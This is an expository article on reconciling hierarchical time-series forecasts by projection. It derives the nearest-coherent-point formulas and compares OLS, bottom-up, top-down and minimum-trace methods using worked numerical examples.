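# Reconciling Hierarchical Forecasts by Projection: Mapping to the Nearest Coherent Point

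## Hierarchies, base forecasts and coherence

Forecast reconciliation is a family of methods that adjust a set of forecasts for a total and its parts so that the parts sum to the total. For example, a country's tourist trips are the sum of the trips to its regions, and a manufacturer's sales are the sum of the sales of its products. A forecaster who predicts each of these quantities separately usually gets a total that differs from the sum of the parts.

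Richard Stone and co-authors adjusted national accounts to fit accounting identities in 1942, before this kind of adjustment was used in forecasting. The present line of work on forecasts starts with *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010), which forecasts every series (one quantity recorded over time) separately and then combines all the forecasts in a regression. *Forecast reconciliation* (Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) interprets such methods geometrically and shows that many popular ones are projections, which here means linear maps that turn any set of forecasts into one that adds up and leave a set unchanged if it already does.

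### Why separate forecasts disagree

In this literature, a hierarchy is a set of series in which some are sums of others. Hyndman and colleagues give two examples from their own work. One of the researchers worked for a maker of disposable tableware that wanted forecasts for all paper plates, for each type of plate, and for each type at each distribution outlet. Another forecast labour turnover in Australia for the whole workforce and for progressively narrower occupational groups, down to 340 "unit groups" such as primary teachers.

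Different people make and use these forecasts. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common division of labour in which regional teams produce the local forecasts and a central office produces the national one. The forecasts also draw on different information. According to *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2015), long-range forecasts of a total rely on the judgement of senior managers, while short-range detailed forecasts mostly come from statistical methods and past sales. Its example is a manufacturer whose strategic forecasts show a boom while its day-to-day forecasts show a stable market, so the company invests for growth but stocks its warehouses for steady demand.

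Even a single analyst with all the data has a reason to forecast the series separately. The bottom-level series can be short and volatile while their total is smooth, so a method that works well at one level may work poorly at the other.

The smallest hierarchy has a total and two parts, here named Total, A and B and always listed in that order. In this example, their forecasts are (100, 40, 50). These are base forecasts, meaning forecasts made separately for each series, before any adjustment. Together they form a vector (an ordered list of numbers), written ŷ and read "y-hat". The forecasts for A and B sum to 90, which is 10 less than the forecast for Total, and this gap is called the incoherence of the forecasts.

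Base forecasts can be incoherent even when each one is defensible. Suppose that over the last two years A went from 50 to 40 and B from 40 to 60, so that Total went from 90 to 100. The analysts for Total and A carry the latest values forward and forecast 100 and 40. The analyst for B distrusts the sudden jump, averages the two years and forecasts 50. The forecasts for A and B then add up to 90, not the 100 forecast for Total.

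If all three analysts had carried the latest value forward, their forecasts would have been (100, 40, 60), and if all three had averaged, they would have been (95, 45, 50). Both sets add up, because applying the same fixed weights to the past values of every series makes the forecast for the total equal the sum of the forecasts for the parts. *Base and coherent forecasts*, a chapter from a textbook draft, gives carrying the latest value forward (the "naïve" method) as an example of the very special circumstances in which base forecasts add up. Forecasters rarely want to use the same weights for every series, since they model each series separately to let the method fit it.

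### The matrices S and U, and the coherent subspace

A set of numbers is coherent if it satisfies the adding-up constraints exactly. Recorded data are coherent, since the total is by definition the sum of its parts. The forecasts (100, 40, 50) therefore cannot all be correct, because 40 and 50 add up to 90, not 100.

Two matrices express the constraints. Let b be the vector of the m bottom-level series, here A and B, and y the vector of all n series, here Total, A and B. The summing matrix S builds the second from the first: y = Sb. The constraint matrix U does the reverse job of checking. The product U'y, where the prime means that U lies on its side as a row, is zero exactly when y is coherent. For the example, n is 3, m is 2, and the two matrices are:

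| Series | S, column for A | S, column for B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first row of S adds A and B to give Total, and the other two rows copy A and B. The transpose U' is the row (1, −1, −1), so U'y is Total minus A minus B. The incoherence of the base forecast is U'ŷ = 100 − 40 − 50 = 10.

In larger hierarchies, U has n − m columns, one for each series that is a sum. *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) constructs U from S. The rows of S that define the sums form a block C, and U' is an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) followed by −C. In the example, C is the single row (1, 1), which again gives (1, −1, −1). *FoReco and FoRecoML* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026), a guide to two software packages, uses C for the whole matrix called U' here.

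For an ordinary hierarchy, S and U carry the same information. U is more convenient when there is no single bottom level. For example, a country's gross domestic product is the sum of incomes and also the sum of expenditures, so one total sits on top of two trees with different parts. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2023), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, show that the constraints are easy to write down in such a case, but finding a matrix to play the role of S takes some algebra, because the analyst must first work out which series are free to vary and which follow from them.

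The three numbers (Total, A, B) are the coordinates of a point in space. The points that satisfy Total = A + B form a plane through the origin, spanned by the two columns of S, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Every coherent point is a weighted sum of these columns. For instance, (90, 40, 50) is 40 times the first plus 50 times the second. No weighted sum gives (100, 40, 50), so that point lies off the plane. In general, the coherent points form an m-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, called the coherent subspace.

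The plane depends only on the constraints. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (2022) allows S to be any matrix whose columns span the coherent subspace, not only a summing matrix. For example, an analyst could start from Total and A and obtain B by subtraction. The columns of S are then (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), which span the same plane.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo call reconciliation a "post-forecasting" procedure and stress that it applies to base forecasts however they were produced, whether by a statistical model or a manager's guess. It turns the n base forecasts into n reconciled forecasts, written ỹ ("y-tilde"), that lie on the coherent subspace. If the base forecasts are (100, 40, 50), one could lower Total to reach (90, 40, 50), raise B to reach (100, 40, 60), or adjust all three to reach (95, 42.5, 52.5). The plane contains infinitely many other coherent points, so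 choosing one requires a rule, and the projection approach uses distance from the base forecasts.

Adjusting every forecast in light of every other can make individual changes hard to justify. In a retail example from Li and colleagues, the forecast for bottled water in one store may change because of forecasts for unrelated products or for the whole company. This can be statistically sound, since errors in different series are often related and totals often carry steadier signals, but a store manager who has to defend the new number may still struggle to explain it.

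### Groupings that cross, and periods of time

Some collections of series do not form a single tree. Sales can be divided by area and then by product, or by product and then by area. If neither order has priority, analysts keep both and call the series grouped. The number of series can grow quickly, as in the Australian tourism data in Athanasopoulos (2014), *Forecasting hierarchical (and grouped) time series*. The country, its 7 states, 27 zones and 76 regions make 111 series, and splitting each by four purposes of travel adds 444 more, for a total of 555. The 304 series that each cover one purpose in one region form the bottom level, and the other 251 are sums of them.

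The parts can also be periods of time. Four quarters, two half-years and the year make a hierarchy of seven series, with the same kind of S. With monthly data, no single tree holds all the groupings, because two-month blocks do not fit inside quarters, but S can still include them all, with one row for each block.

### Bottom-up and top-down

Before reconciliation, forecasters mostly avoided incoherence by forecasting one level of the hierarchy and calculating the rest. The bottom-up method is to forecast only the bottom-level series and add them up. The top-down method is to forecast only Total and divide it among the parts in fixed shares.

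The shares can come from several places. OTexts' *Single level approaches*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, gives two rules based on history: average each part's past share, or divide each part's past average by the past average of the total. A third rule takes the shares from forecasts of the parts. With the two years of data invented above, the results are:

| Method | Total | A | B |
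|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Bottom-up | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Top-down, average of past shares | 100 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Top-down, share of past averages | 100 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Top-down, shares from forecasts | 100 | 44.4 | 55.6 |

Bottom-up forecasting does not use the forecast of 100 for Total, so it loses any pattern that shows up only in the aggregate, such as a trend that noise hides in the individual series. It does keep every detail of those series, though OTexts warns that they can be noisy and hard to model.

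Top-down forecasting from past shares has the opposite defect, since it ignores the forecasts of 40 and 50 for A and B. It also ignores their seasonal patterns and special events, and misses any change in their shares. Taking the shares from forecasts fixes part of this, and OTexts reports that it tends to work better than the other top-down rules. But it uses only the ratio of 40 to 50, so base forecasts of (100, 4, 5) would produce the same last row of the table. The method still doesn't use the evidence that the parts add up to 90 and not 100. Middle-out forecasting is a compromise that starts from an intermediate level, adding upwards and dividing downwards, but it also draws on only one level.

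Hyndman and colleagues survey a long dispute over whether top-down or bottom-up forecasting is more accurate. Grunfeld and Griliches argued in 1960 that detailed data contain many errors, which favours top-down. Orcutt, Watts and Edwards argued in 1968 that adding series together destroys substantial information, which favours bottom-up. Most of the empirical studies in the survey favoured bottom-up, including one on telephone demand and one on company earnings by market segment. Dangerfield and Morris built artificial hierarchies with two parts each, much like the running example, and found bottom-up more accurate, especially when the two parts were highly correlated. Schwarzkopf and co-authors also favoured bottom-up, except when the bottom-level data are missing or unreliable. The most useful answer came from theoretical work by Tiao and Guttman and by Kohn, which found that the more accurate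 method depends on how the component series vary together.

### Forecast errors

A forecast's error is the outcome minus the forecast. If the outcome in the example is (96, 42, 54), the base forecasts have errors (−4, 2, 4).

A forecast is biased if the mean of its errors, their average over many occasions, is not zero, as when a sales office predicts too much year after year. The variance of the errors is their average squared deviation from their mean, so it is large when the errors are widely scattered. The covariance of two forecasts' errors is the average product of their deviations from their own means, and it is positive if the two errors tend to be above their means together and below them together.

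Subtracting the errors of A and B from the error of Total gives −4 − 2 − 4 = −10, which is the incoherence with its sign reversed. Any other outcome would also give −10, because the outcomes of A and B always sum to the outcome of Total. So we know before the outcome arrives that at least one of the three base forecasts must be wrong, but the incoherence alone does not identify which one.

Past errors can help with that. Their variances and covariances go into a square table, the error covariance matrix W, with the variances on the diagonal. For Total, A and B, W holds three variances and three distinct covariances. For the 555 tourism series, it holds 555 variances and 153,735 distinct covariances, and a forecaster who wants the full matrix has to estimate them all from past errors.

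## Finding the nearest coherent point

Finding the coherent point closest to the base forecasts requires a way to measure distance. The simplest is ordinary distance, whose square is the sum of the squared changes in each forecast. For the base forecasts (100, 40, 50), lowering Total to 90 gives a squared distance of 10² = 100, and so does raising B to 60. Moving to (95, 42.5, 52.5) gives 25 + 6.25 + 6.25 = 37.5, so it is closer than the other two.

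Ordinary distance treats a one-unit change as equally serious in every series. A forecaster who trusts the forecasts for A and B more than the forecast for Total may want changes in A and B to count for more. The general squared distance from ŷ to a point y is

(y − ŷ)'M(y − ŷ),

where M is a symmetric n × n matrix of weights. If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared distance. Other numbers on the diagonal give each squared change its own weight. Entries off the diagonal bring in products of changes in two series, so that moving two forecasts together can count for more or less than moving each alone. M must be positive definite, which means that any move at all has a positive squared distance.

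The task is then to find the y that minimises this quantity subject to U'y = 0.

### Solving the minimisation

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*, solve this problem with Lagrange multipliers, and they trace the approach to Stone's work on national accounts and to a 1978 paper by Byron on large accounting tables. The method adds each constraint, multiplied by an unknown number, to the quantity to be minimised. With the unknown numbers in a vector λ, one for each column of U, this gives

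L = (y − ŷ)'M(y − ŷ) + 2λ'U'y.

The factor 2 only keeps the later lines tidy. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to y is zero:

2M(y − ŷ) + 2Uλ = 0, so y = ŷ − M⁻¹Uλ.

The solution is therefore the base forecast minus some combination of the columns of M⁻¹U, and only λ remains unknown. Multiplying both sides by U' makes the left side zero, because y must be coherent:

0 = U'ŷ − U'M⁻¹Uλ, so λ = (U'M⁻¹U)⁻¹U'ŷ.

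Putting this λ back into the expression for y gives the reconciled forecast:

**ỹ = ŷ − M⁻¹U(U'M⁻¹U)⁻¹U'ŷ.**

From right to left, U'ŷ is the incoherence, (U'M⁻¹U)⁻¹ scales it, and M⁻¹U spreads it over the series. If the base forecasts are coherent, U'ŷ = 0 and the projection leaves them unchanged.

A zero derivative alone does not prove that ỹ is the minimum. To prove it, let y be any other coherent point. Since y − ŷ = (ỹ − ŷ) + (y − ỹ), the squared distance from ŷ to y is the squared distance from ŷ to ỹ, plus the squared distance from ỹ to y, plus twice the cross term (y − ỹ)'M(ỹ − ŷ). Because M(ỹ − ŷ) = −Uλ, the cross term equals −(y − ỹ)'Uλ, which is zero because both y and ỹ satisfy the constraints. The squared distance from ŷ to y therefore exceeds the squared distance from ŷ to ỹ by the squared distance between y and ỹ, as in Pythagoras's theorem, so ỹ is the only nearest coherent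 point.

### Two sets of weights

With equal weights, M and M⁻¹ are both the identity matrix. For the three-series hierarchy, U = (1, −1, −1)', so U'M⁻¹U = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and λ = 10/3. The formula subtracts 10/3 from Total and adds 10/3 to A and to B:

ỹ = (100, 40, 50) − 3.33 × (1, −1, −1) = (96.67, 43.33, 53.33).

The projection splits the incoherence of 10 evenly among the three forecasts. The squared distance is 3 × 3.33² = 33.3, a little below the 37.5 for (95, 42.5, 52.5).

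Each reconciled number is also a weighted average of two forecasts of the same series. The direct forecast for Total is 100, and the forecasts for A and B sum to 90, so the reconciled Total is two-thirds of 100 plus one-third of 90, or 96.67. Likewise, the direct forecast for A is 40, and subtracting the forecast for B from the forecast for Total gives 50, so the reconciled A is two-thirds of 40 plus one-third of 50, or 43.33. Reconciliation therefore uses the forecast for B to revise the forecast for A, unlike bottom-up forecasting or top-down forecasting from past shares.

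Now let M⁻¹ have 16, 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. M then has the reciprocals 1/16, 1/4 and 1/4, so a change in Total counts for a quarter as much as an equal change in A or B. Such weights usually come from the size of past forecast errors. The steps are the same as before:

- M⁻¹U = (16, −4, −4)
- U'M⁻¹U = 16 + 4 + 4 = 24
- λ = 10/24
- ỹ = (100, 40, 50) − (10/24) × (16, −4, −4) = (93.33, 41.67, 51.67)

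Total absorbs 6.67 of the incoherence, and A and B absorb 1.67 each. In general, when M is diagonal and the only constraint is that the parts sum to the total, each series absorbs a share proportional to its entry in M. The new point is farther from the base forecasts than the equal-weights point in ordinary squared distance (50 against 33.3), but closer in weighted squared distance (4.17 against 6.25).

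The off-diagonal entries of M⁻¹ affect the result only through M⁻¹U, which changes how to read an example in *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025). In the order (Total, A, B), the base forecasts are (8.7, 1.5, 5.6), with an incoherence of 1.6. Equal weights give (8.17, 2.03, 6.13). The paper also uses a full M⁻¹ built from the variances and covariances of forecast errors, with 16.6, 4 and 9 on the diagonal and sizeable off-diagonal entries, and obtains (7.80, 1.72, 6.09).

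The off-diagonal entries don't affect that second answer. M⁻¹U is (4.98, −1.2, −2.7), which is 0.3 times (16.6, −4, −9), and a constant factor cancels in the formula. A diagonal matrix with entries 16.6, 4 and 9 would therefore give the same forecasts. The covariances cancel because the matrix behind the example describes errors that themselves add up, which real base forecast errors seldom do.

### The same point from the bottom level up

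The summing matrix S leads to the same point without any constraint. Every coherent point has the form y = Sb for some vector b of bottom-level values, so one can minimise the distance over b directly:

(Sb − ŷ)'M(Sb − ŷ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives S'M(Sb − ŷ) = 0, so b = (S'MS)⁻¹S'Mŷ. Multiplying by S produces all n reconciled forecasts:

**ỹ = S(S'MS)⁻¹S'Mŷ.**

In the equal-weights example, S'ŷ adds the forecast for Total to each part's forecast and gives (140, 150). S'S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse is one-third of the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying this inverse by S'ŷ gives b = (130/3, 160/3) ≈ (43.33, 53.33), as before.

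The two formulas must agree, since both give the unique nearest point in the same subspace. The algebra also confirms it directly, and the key fact is that U'S = 0, because every column of S is coherent. Call the two matrices that multiply ŷ

P₁ = S(S'MS)⁻¹S'M and P₂ = I − M⁻¹U(U'M⁻¹U)⁻¹U'.

P₁ and P₂ both leave the columns of S unchanged. P₁S = S because (S'MS)⁻¹S'MS is the identity, and P₂S = S because U'S = 0. Both also map the columns of M⁻¹U to zero, P₁ because S'MM⁻¹U = S'U = 0 and P₂ because it subtracts those columns from themselves. The m columns of S and the n − m columns of M⁻¹U together span the n-dimensional space. Since P₁ and P₂ agree on all of these columns, they are equal.

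Di Fonzo and Girolimetto prove the equivalence another way. They compute the reconciled vector from the constraints, pick out its bottom-level entries, and match the result with the formula written in terms of S.

### Orthogonal and oblique projection

The matrix P in ỹ = Pŷ is a projection for every choice of M, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once (PP = P).

With equal weights, the forecasts move along the direction (−1, 1, 1), which is perpendicular to the plane Total = A + B, so the projection is orthogonal in the ordinary geometric sense. With weights of 16, 4 and 4, they move along (−4, 1, 1), about 35 degrees from the perpendicular, so the projection is oblique in that same sense.

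But the slanted move becomes perpendicular when Total is measured in units of 4 and A and B in units of 2, the square roots of 16 and 4. On this scale, the base forecasts are (25, 20, 25), and the condition Total = A + B becomes 4 × Total = 2 × A + 2 × B. The direction perpendicular to the plane of points that satisfy this condition is (−2, 1, 1). The move of (−6.67, 1.67, 1.67) becomes (−1.67, 0.83, 0.83), which points in that direction.

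For any M, the adjustment is perpendicular to the coherent subspace if two moves v and w count as perpendicular when v'Mw = 0. A move within the subspace has the form v = Sb, and the adjustment is w = −M⁻¹Uλ, so v'Mw = −b'S'Uλ = 0.

This is why papers on reconciliation use opposite terms for the same operation. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) describes the usual method as an orthogonal projection with respect to some distance. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls the same weighted formula an oblique projection. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) reserves "orthogonal" for equal weights and uses "oblique" when the weights come from the full error covariance.

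### Every projection is a nearest-point map

The converse is also true: any projection onto the coherent subspace, however someone came up with it, gives the nearest coherent point in some distance. What distinguishes one such projection from another is the directions in which it moves incoherent points. Collect these directions as the n − m columns of a matrix N, and set

M⁻¹ = SS' + NN'.

M⁻¹ is positive definite because the columns of S and N together span the whole space. Since S'U = 0, multiplying by U removes the S part and leaves M⁻¹U = N(N'U). The matrix N'U is square, and it is invertible because the columns of S and N span the whole space. The columns of M⁻¹U therefore span the same space as the columns of N, so the nearest-point map for this M is the given projection.

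Bottom-up forecasting is such a projection. It changes only the forecast for Total, so the only direction of movement is (1, 0, 0). For the three-series hierarchy, SS' has rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and NN' adds 1 to the top left entry:

| M⁻¹ for bottom-up | Total | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula then gives M⁻¹U = (3 − 1 − 1, 1 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0, 0) and U'M⁻¹U = 1. The adjustment subtracts the whole incoherence of 10 from Total, which gives (90, 40, 50).

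The distance itself shows why. If the forecasts change by t, a and b, inverting M⁻¹ gives the squared distance

(t − a − b)² + a² + b².

The term t − a − b is the change in incoherence. Moving to any coherent point removes the full 10, so its square is always 100 and doesn't affect which point is nearest. That depends only on a² + b², which is smallest when A and B do not move.

Other projections of the same base forecasts differ only in the direction of the move:

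| Rule | Direction (Total, A, B) | Reconciled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (−1, 1, 1) | (96.67, 43.33, 53.33) |
| M⁻¹ = diag(16, 4, 4) | (−4, 1, 1) | (93.33, 41.67, 51.67) |
| Bottom-up | (−1, 0, 0) | (90, 40, 50) |
| Keep Total, move A and B equally | (0, 1, 1) | (100, 45, 55) |
| Keep Total and A | (0, 0, 1) | (100, 40, 60) |

Mathematicians studied the link between distances and projections before it was used in forecasting. *Oblique projections and Schur complements*, by Corach, Maestripieri and Stojanoff, covers subspaces that may have infinitely many dimensions. For each positive and invertible weighting, there is a unique projection onto a given subspace that is orthogonal in that weighting, but many weightings share the same projection. For example, multiplying M by a constant leaves the projection unchanged, as does replacing SS' with 5SS' in the construction above.

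The converse also implies that any coherent point, however absurd, is nearest to the base forecasts under some choice of M. For example, the move from the base forecasts (100, 40, 50) to the coherent point (1000, 500, 500) is (900, 460, 450). Using this move as N gives a positive definite M for which (1000, 500, 500) is the nearest coherent point. Nearness is therefore a reason to prefer one reconciled forecast over another only when there is a reason to prefer one M, and it guarantees greater accuracy only in the distance that M defines.

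### Which formula is cheaper

In most applications the forecaster starts with M⁻¹, because it is an estimate of the error covariance. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo compare the two formulas for this case. The formula in S requires inverting the n × n matrix M⁻¹ and then the m × m matrix S'MS. The formula in U requires inverting only U'M⁻¹U, which has one row and column for each constraint.

The Australian tourism data has 555 series, 304 of them at the bottom level. The S formula therefore requires inverting two matrices, of sizes 555 and 304, while the other formula requires inverting only one, of size 251. The work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size, so the inversions for the S formula take more than twelve times as much work.

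The U formula's advantage can disappear when M⁻¹ is diagonal, since inverting a diagonal matrix only means taking reciprocals. The main work is then inverting an m × m matrix for the S formula or an (n − m) × (n − m) matrix for the U formula. A tree in which each sum has several parts has fewer sums than bottom-level series, so the U formula has the smaller matrix. Overlapping groupings can reverse this. A year of monthly data with all its sums over two, three, four, six and twelve months has 28 values, 12 months and 16 sums, so the S formula has the smaller matrix. The S formula is also the natural choice if the forecaster specifies M itself, because it never uses M⁻¹.

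The formula in U also has the practical advantage of working when M⁻¹ has no inverse. Suppose management has already published the forecast for Total and will not revise it. We can set M⁻¹ = diag(0, 1, 1), where the zero acts like an infinite weight on changes in Total. Then M⁻¹U = (0, −1, −1) and U'M⁻¹U = 2, and the reconciled forecasts are (100, 45, 55). The S formula doesn't work here because it requires M, which does not exist. Similarly, diag(1, 0, 0) produces bottom-up forecasts with less effort than the full matrix above, although it does not define a distance.

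### Constraints that do not form a tree

The derivation with U requires only that the constraints are linear and that none of them follows from the others, so the series don't have to form a tree and the constraints don't have to be sums. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (Principato, Stoltz and colleagues, 2024) allows any real coefficients in the constraints, so a series can be a weighted average of others or a difference between them.

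Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard example. Suppose the base forecasts are 100 for GDP, 55 for wages, 40 for profits, 70 for consumption and 36 for investment, with no other components on the income or expenditure side. GDP should equal both wages plus profits, which come to 95, and consumption plus investment, which come to 106.

If a forecaster reconciles each side separately with equal weights, the income side gives a GDP of 98.33 and the expenditure side gives 102. The average, 100.17, does not equal the sum of either set of components.

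The joint calculation puts both constraints into one matrix, U', with rows (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −1, −1). The incoherence is now the pair (5, −6), and U'U has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Solving for the multipliers gives λ = (2.625, −2.875). Wages and profits each rise by 2.625, consumption and investment each fall by 2.875, and GDP rises by the difference, 0.25. The reconciled GDP is 100.25, which equals 57.625 + 42.625 on the income side and 67.125 + 33.125 on the expenditure side.

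Bisaglia, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides*, did this for 95 quarterly series from the Australian national accounts. Earlier work had reconciled the income and expenditure sides separately, which left two different forecasts of GDP. Their U' has 33 rows. One row sets GDP equal to the sum of 10 income components, another sets it equal to the sum of 53 expenditure components, and the other 31 define the intermediate sums on each side. The formula was already known as another way of writing the regression method, but Bisaglia and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it on hierarchies that share only their top series.

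Such systems also have a matrix S, but it has to be worked out. In the five-series example, GDP must equal consumption plus investment, and wages must equal consumption plus investment minus profits. Profits, consumption and investment are free to vary, and the wages row of S has a −1 for profits. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo automate the derivation of S with row reduction, the procedure for solving simultaneous equations by adding and subtracting them. It rewrites U' so that one group of columns forms an identity matrix. The series in those columns are constrained, and the remaining columns supply the coefficients that express them in terms of the free series. For the Australian accounts, this leaves 62 free series.

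Row reduction also removes redundant constraints. If one constraint follows from the others, U'M⁻¹U has no inverse and the calculation fails. It is easy to include a redundant constraint by accident. Suppose a company divides its sales by two regions and also by two products. The obvious list has six constraints: Total is the sum of the regions, Total is the sum of the products, and each region and each product is the sum of two bottom-level series. But only five constraints can be independent, because four of the nine series are at the bottom level, and any one of the six follows from the rest. The problem is worse in Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's application to European GDP, which combines three ways of measuring GDP with 19 countries.

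The same U can also include constraints across time. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto examine an earlier procedure that reconciles quarters, half-years and years for each series, and then reconciles the series with each other. Each step is a projection, but the second can undo the first, so the procedure ends by averaging the projection matrices from the second step. Reversing the order of the two steps changes the forecasts of Australian GDP by up to about 0.4%. Alternating the two steps repeatedly makes the forecasts coherent across both time and series (after 14 or 15 rounds in one test), but the result still depends on which step comes first. A single projection with all the constraints in U avoids this problem because it has no separate steps.

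The derivation also extends to several forecasts of each series, for example from competing models. *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (2024) develops this case from the constraint form. *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026), which applies the idea to electricity prices, again uses a Lagrangian to minimise the weighted distance from one coherent vector to all the forecasts at once. The solution is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the competing forecasts, then projecting it onto the coherent subspace using weights that reflect how precise the average is.

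## Optimal combination: choosing the distance from forecast errors

Every projection gives the nearest coherent point for some M, so forecasters cannot choose between projections on geometry alone. They usually choose M based on the errors of the base forecasts.

### Reconciliation as a regression

Hyndman and colleagues treated the base forecasts as data in a regression. Let β be the vector of means of the future bottom-level values, given everything observed so far. The means of all n series are then Sβ, and each base forecast is an estimate of one of them:

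ŷ = Sβ + ε.

The vector ε holds the coherence errors, which are the gaps between the base forecasts and the true means. They are not the same as forecast errors, because an outcome also departs from its mean by chance. In the example, the model consists of three equations:

- 100 = β_A + β_B + ε_Total
- 40 = β_A + ε_A
- 50 = β_B + ε_B

There are three observations and only two unknown means, so no choice of means makes all three errors zero. The regression method determines how the error is divided among the observations.

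Suppose the coherence errors have mean zero and a known covariance matrix Σ. Generalised least squares (GLS) then chooses the β that minimises (ŷ − Sβ)'Σ⁻¹(ŷ − Sβ). This is the squared distance from the base forecasts to the coherent point Sβ, with M = Σ⁻¹, so the solution is the projection already derived:

ỹ = S(S'Σ⁻¹S)⁻¹S'Σ⁻¹ŷ.

*Hierarchical learning, forecasting coherent spatio-temporal individual and aggregated building loads* (2023) leaves out β and defines GLS as finding the coherent ỹ that minimises (ỹ − ŷ)'Σ⁻¹(ỹ − ŷ). The regression formulation justifies this distance statistically, because the GLS estimate has the smallest variance among all unbiased estimates of β that are linear in the base forecasts.

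### Why the residuals do not reveal Σ

A regression normally estimates the error covariance from its residuals. Here the residuals are ŷ − ỹ, the adjustments with their signs reversed, and they depend on the base forecasts only through the incoherence U'ŷ. In the three-series hierarchy, every past residual is a multiple of one fixed vector, so even a long record of residuals shows only how much the incoherence varies.

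The variance of the incoherence is a single number, while Σ has six distinct entries. For example, the variance is 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 if Σ = diag(16, 4, 4), and it is also 24 if Σ = diag(4, 4, 16). No amount of data on incoherence can distinguish these two matrices, yet the first gives reconciled forecasts of (93.33, 41.67, 51.67) and the second gives (98.33, 41.67, 56.67).

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, showed that Σ is not identifiable in general, because different values of Σ fit the same data equally well. In the Australian tourism data, the covariance matrix of the 251 incoherences has 31,626 distinct entries, too few to determine the 154,290 in Σ.

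### Ordinary least squares

Hyndman and colleagues avoided estimating Σ by assuming that the coherence errors approximately add up, so that the error for Total is close to the sum of the errors for A and B. Then Σ = SVS', where V is the covariance matrix of the bottom-level coherence errors.

This Σ has no inverse, because it is an n × n matrix built from only m independent errors. Hyndman and colleagues therefore used the Moore-Penrose generalised inverse, a standard substitute that exists for every matrix. Here it is

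Σ⁺ = S(S'S)⁻¹V⁻¹(S'S)⁻¹S'.

Multiplying gives S'Σ⁺ = V⁻¹(S'S)⁻¹S' and S'Σ⁺S = V⁻¹. In the GLS formula, V⁻¹ and its inverse cancel:

(S'Σ⁺S)⁻¹S'Σ⁺ = (S'S)⁻¹S'.

For any V, the result is ordinary least squares (OLS), the projection with equal weights. The forecaster can compute it without an error covariance, but still needs one for prediction intervals.

If the coherence errors added up exactly, the base forecasts would be coherent, and every projection would leave them unchanged. Bottom-up and OLS forecasts would then have the same bottom-level covariance V, so this assumption gives no reason to prefer OLS to bottom-up. The equal weights come from the generalised inverse, whose definition uses Euclidean orthogonality.

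Wickramasuriya attributes to the OLS method the simpler assumption that Σ = kI, meaning that the coherence errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance k in every series. GLS then reduces to OLS because k cancels, and no generalised inverse is needed. This assumption permits incoherence, but it is strong when the series differ greatly in size.

In a hierarchy with one total and m parts, OLS moves every forecast by the incoherence divided by m + 1. If there are 99 parts and the total forecast exceeds their sum by 500, OLS lowers the total by 5 and raises each part by 5, whether the part sells 20 units or 10,000.

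### Minimum trace

Wickramasuriya and colleagues started from the errors that a forecaster can observe, e = y − ŷ, whose covariance matrix is W. Their method, minimum trace (MinT), uses the linear rule that makes the reconciled errors as small as possible on average.

Let G be an m × n matrix that turns the n base forecasts into m bottom-level forecasts. The reconciled forecasts are ỹ = SGŷ. MinT requires GS = I, which makes SG a projection and also keeps unbiased base forecasts unbiased. Since the outcome y is coherent, SGy = y, and the reconciled error is

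y − SGŷ = SGy − SGŷ = SGe.

The covariance matrix of the reconciled forecast errors is SGWG'S'. Its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) adds up the error variances of all n series. MinT chooses G to minimise this trace subject to GS = I.

The sum weights every series equally, which may not suit the user. Forecasts of GDP, for example, attract more attention than forecasts of investment or exports. *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation* (Ando and Narita, 2024) therefore considers a weighted version, tr(QSGWG'S'), where Q might be a diagonal matrix with a large entry for GDP. The derivation also covers the ordinary sum, which is the case Q = I.

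With a matrix Λ of multipliers for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives

S'QSGW = ΛS', so S'QSG = ΛS'W⁻¹.

Multiplying on the right by S and using GS = I gives

S'QS = ΛS'W⁻¹S, so Λ = S'QS(S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹.

Putting this Λ back into the previous line leaves S'QS at the front of both sides, where it cancels:

**G = (S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹S'W⁻¹.**

The best G does not depend on the weights in Q. Ando and Narita state this result for any symmetric and invertible Q, but the weights should not be negative either, since a negative weight would reward large errors. Some weights can be zero as long as S'QS is still invertible. For example, Q = diag(0, 1, 1) counts only the errors of A and B and gives the same best G.

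That example also explains an oddity in the original proof by Wickramasuriya and colleagues, which minimises the sum of the bottom-level variances instead of the larger sum of all variances. Ando and Narita point out that minimising a lower bound does not in general minimise the original function. Their counterexample is 2x² − 4x + 4, which is never below x² but has its minimum at x = 1 rather than x = 0. For MinT, the same solution does minimise both sums.

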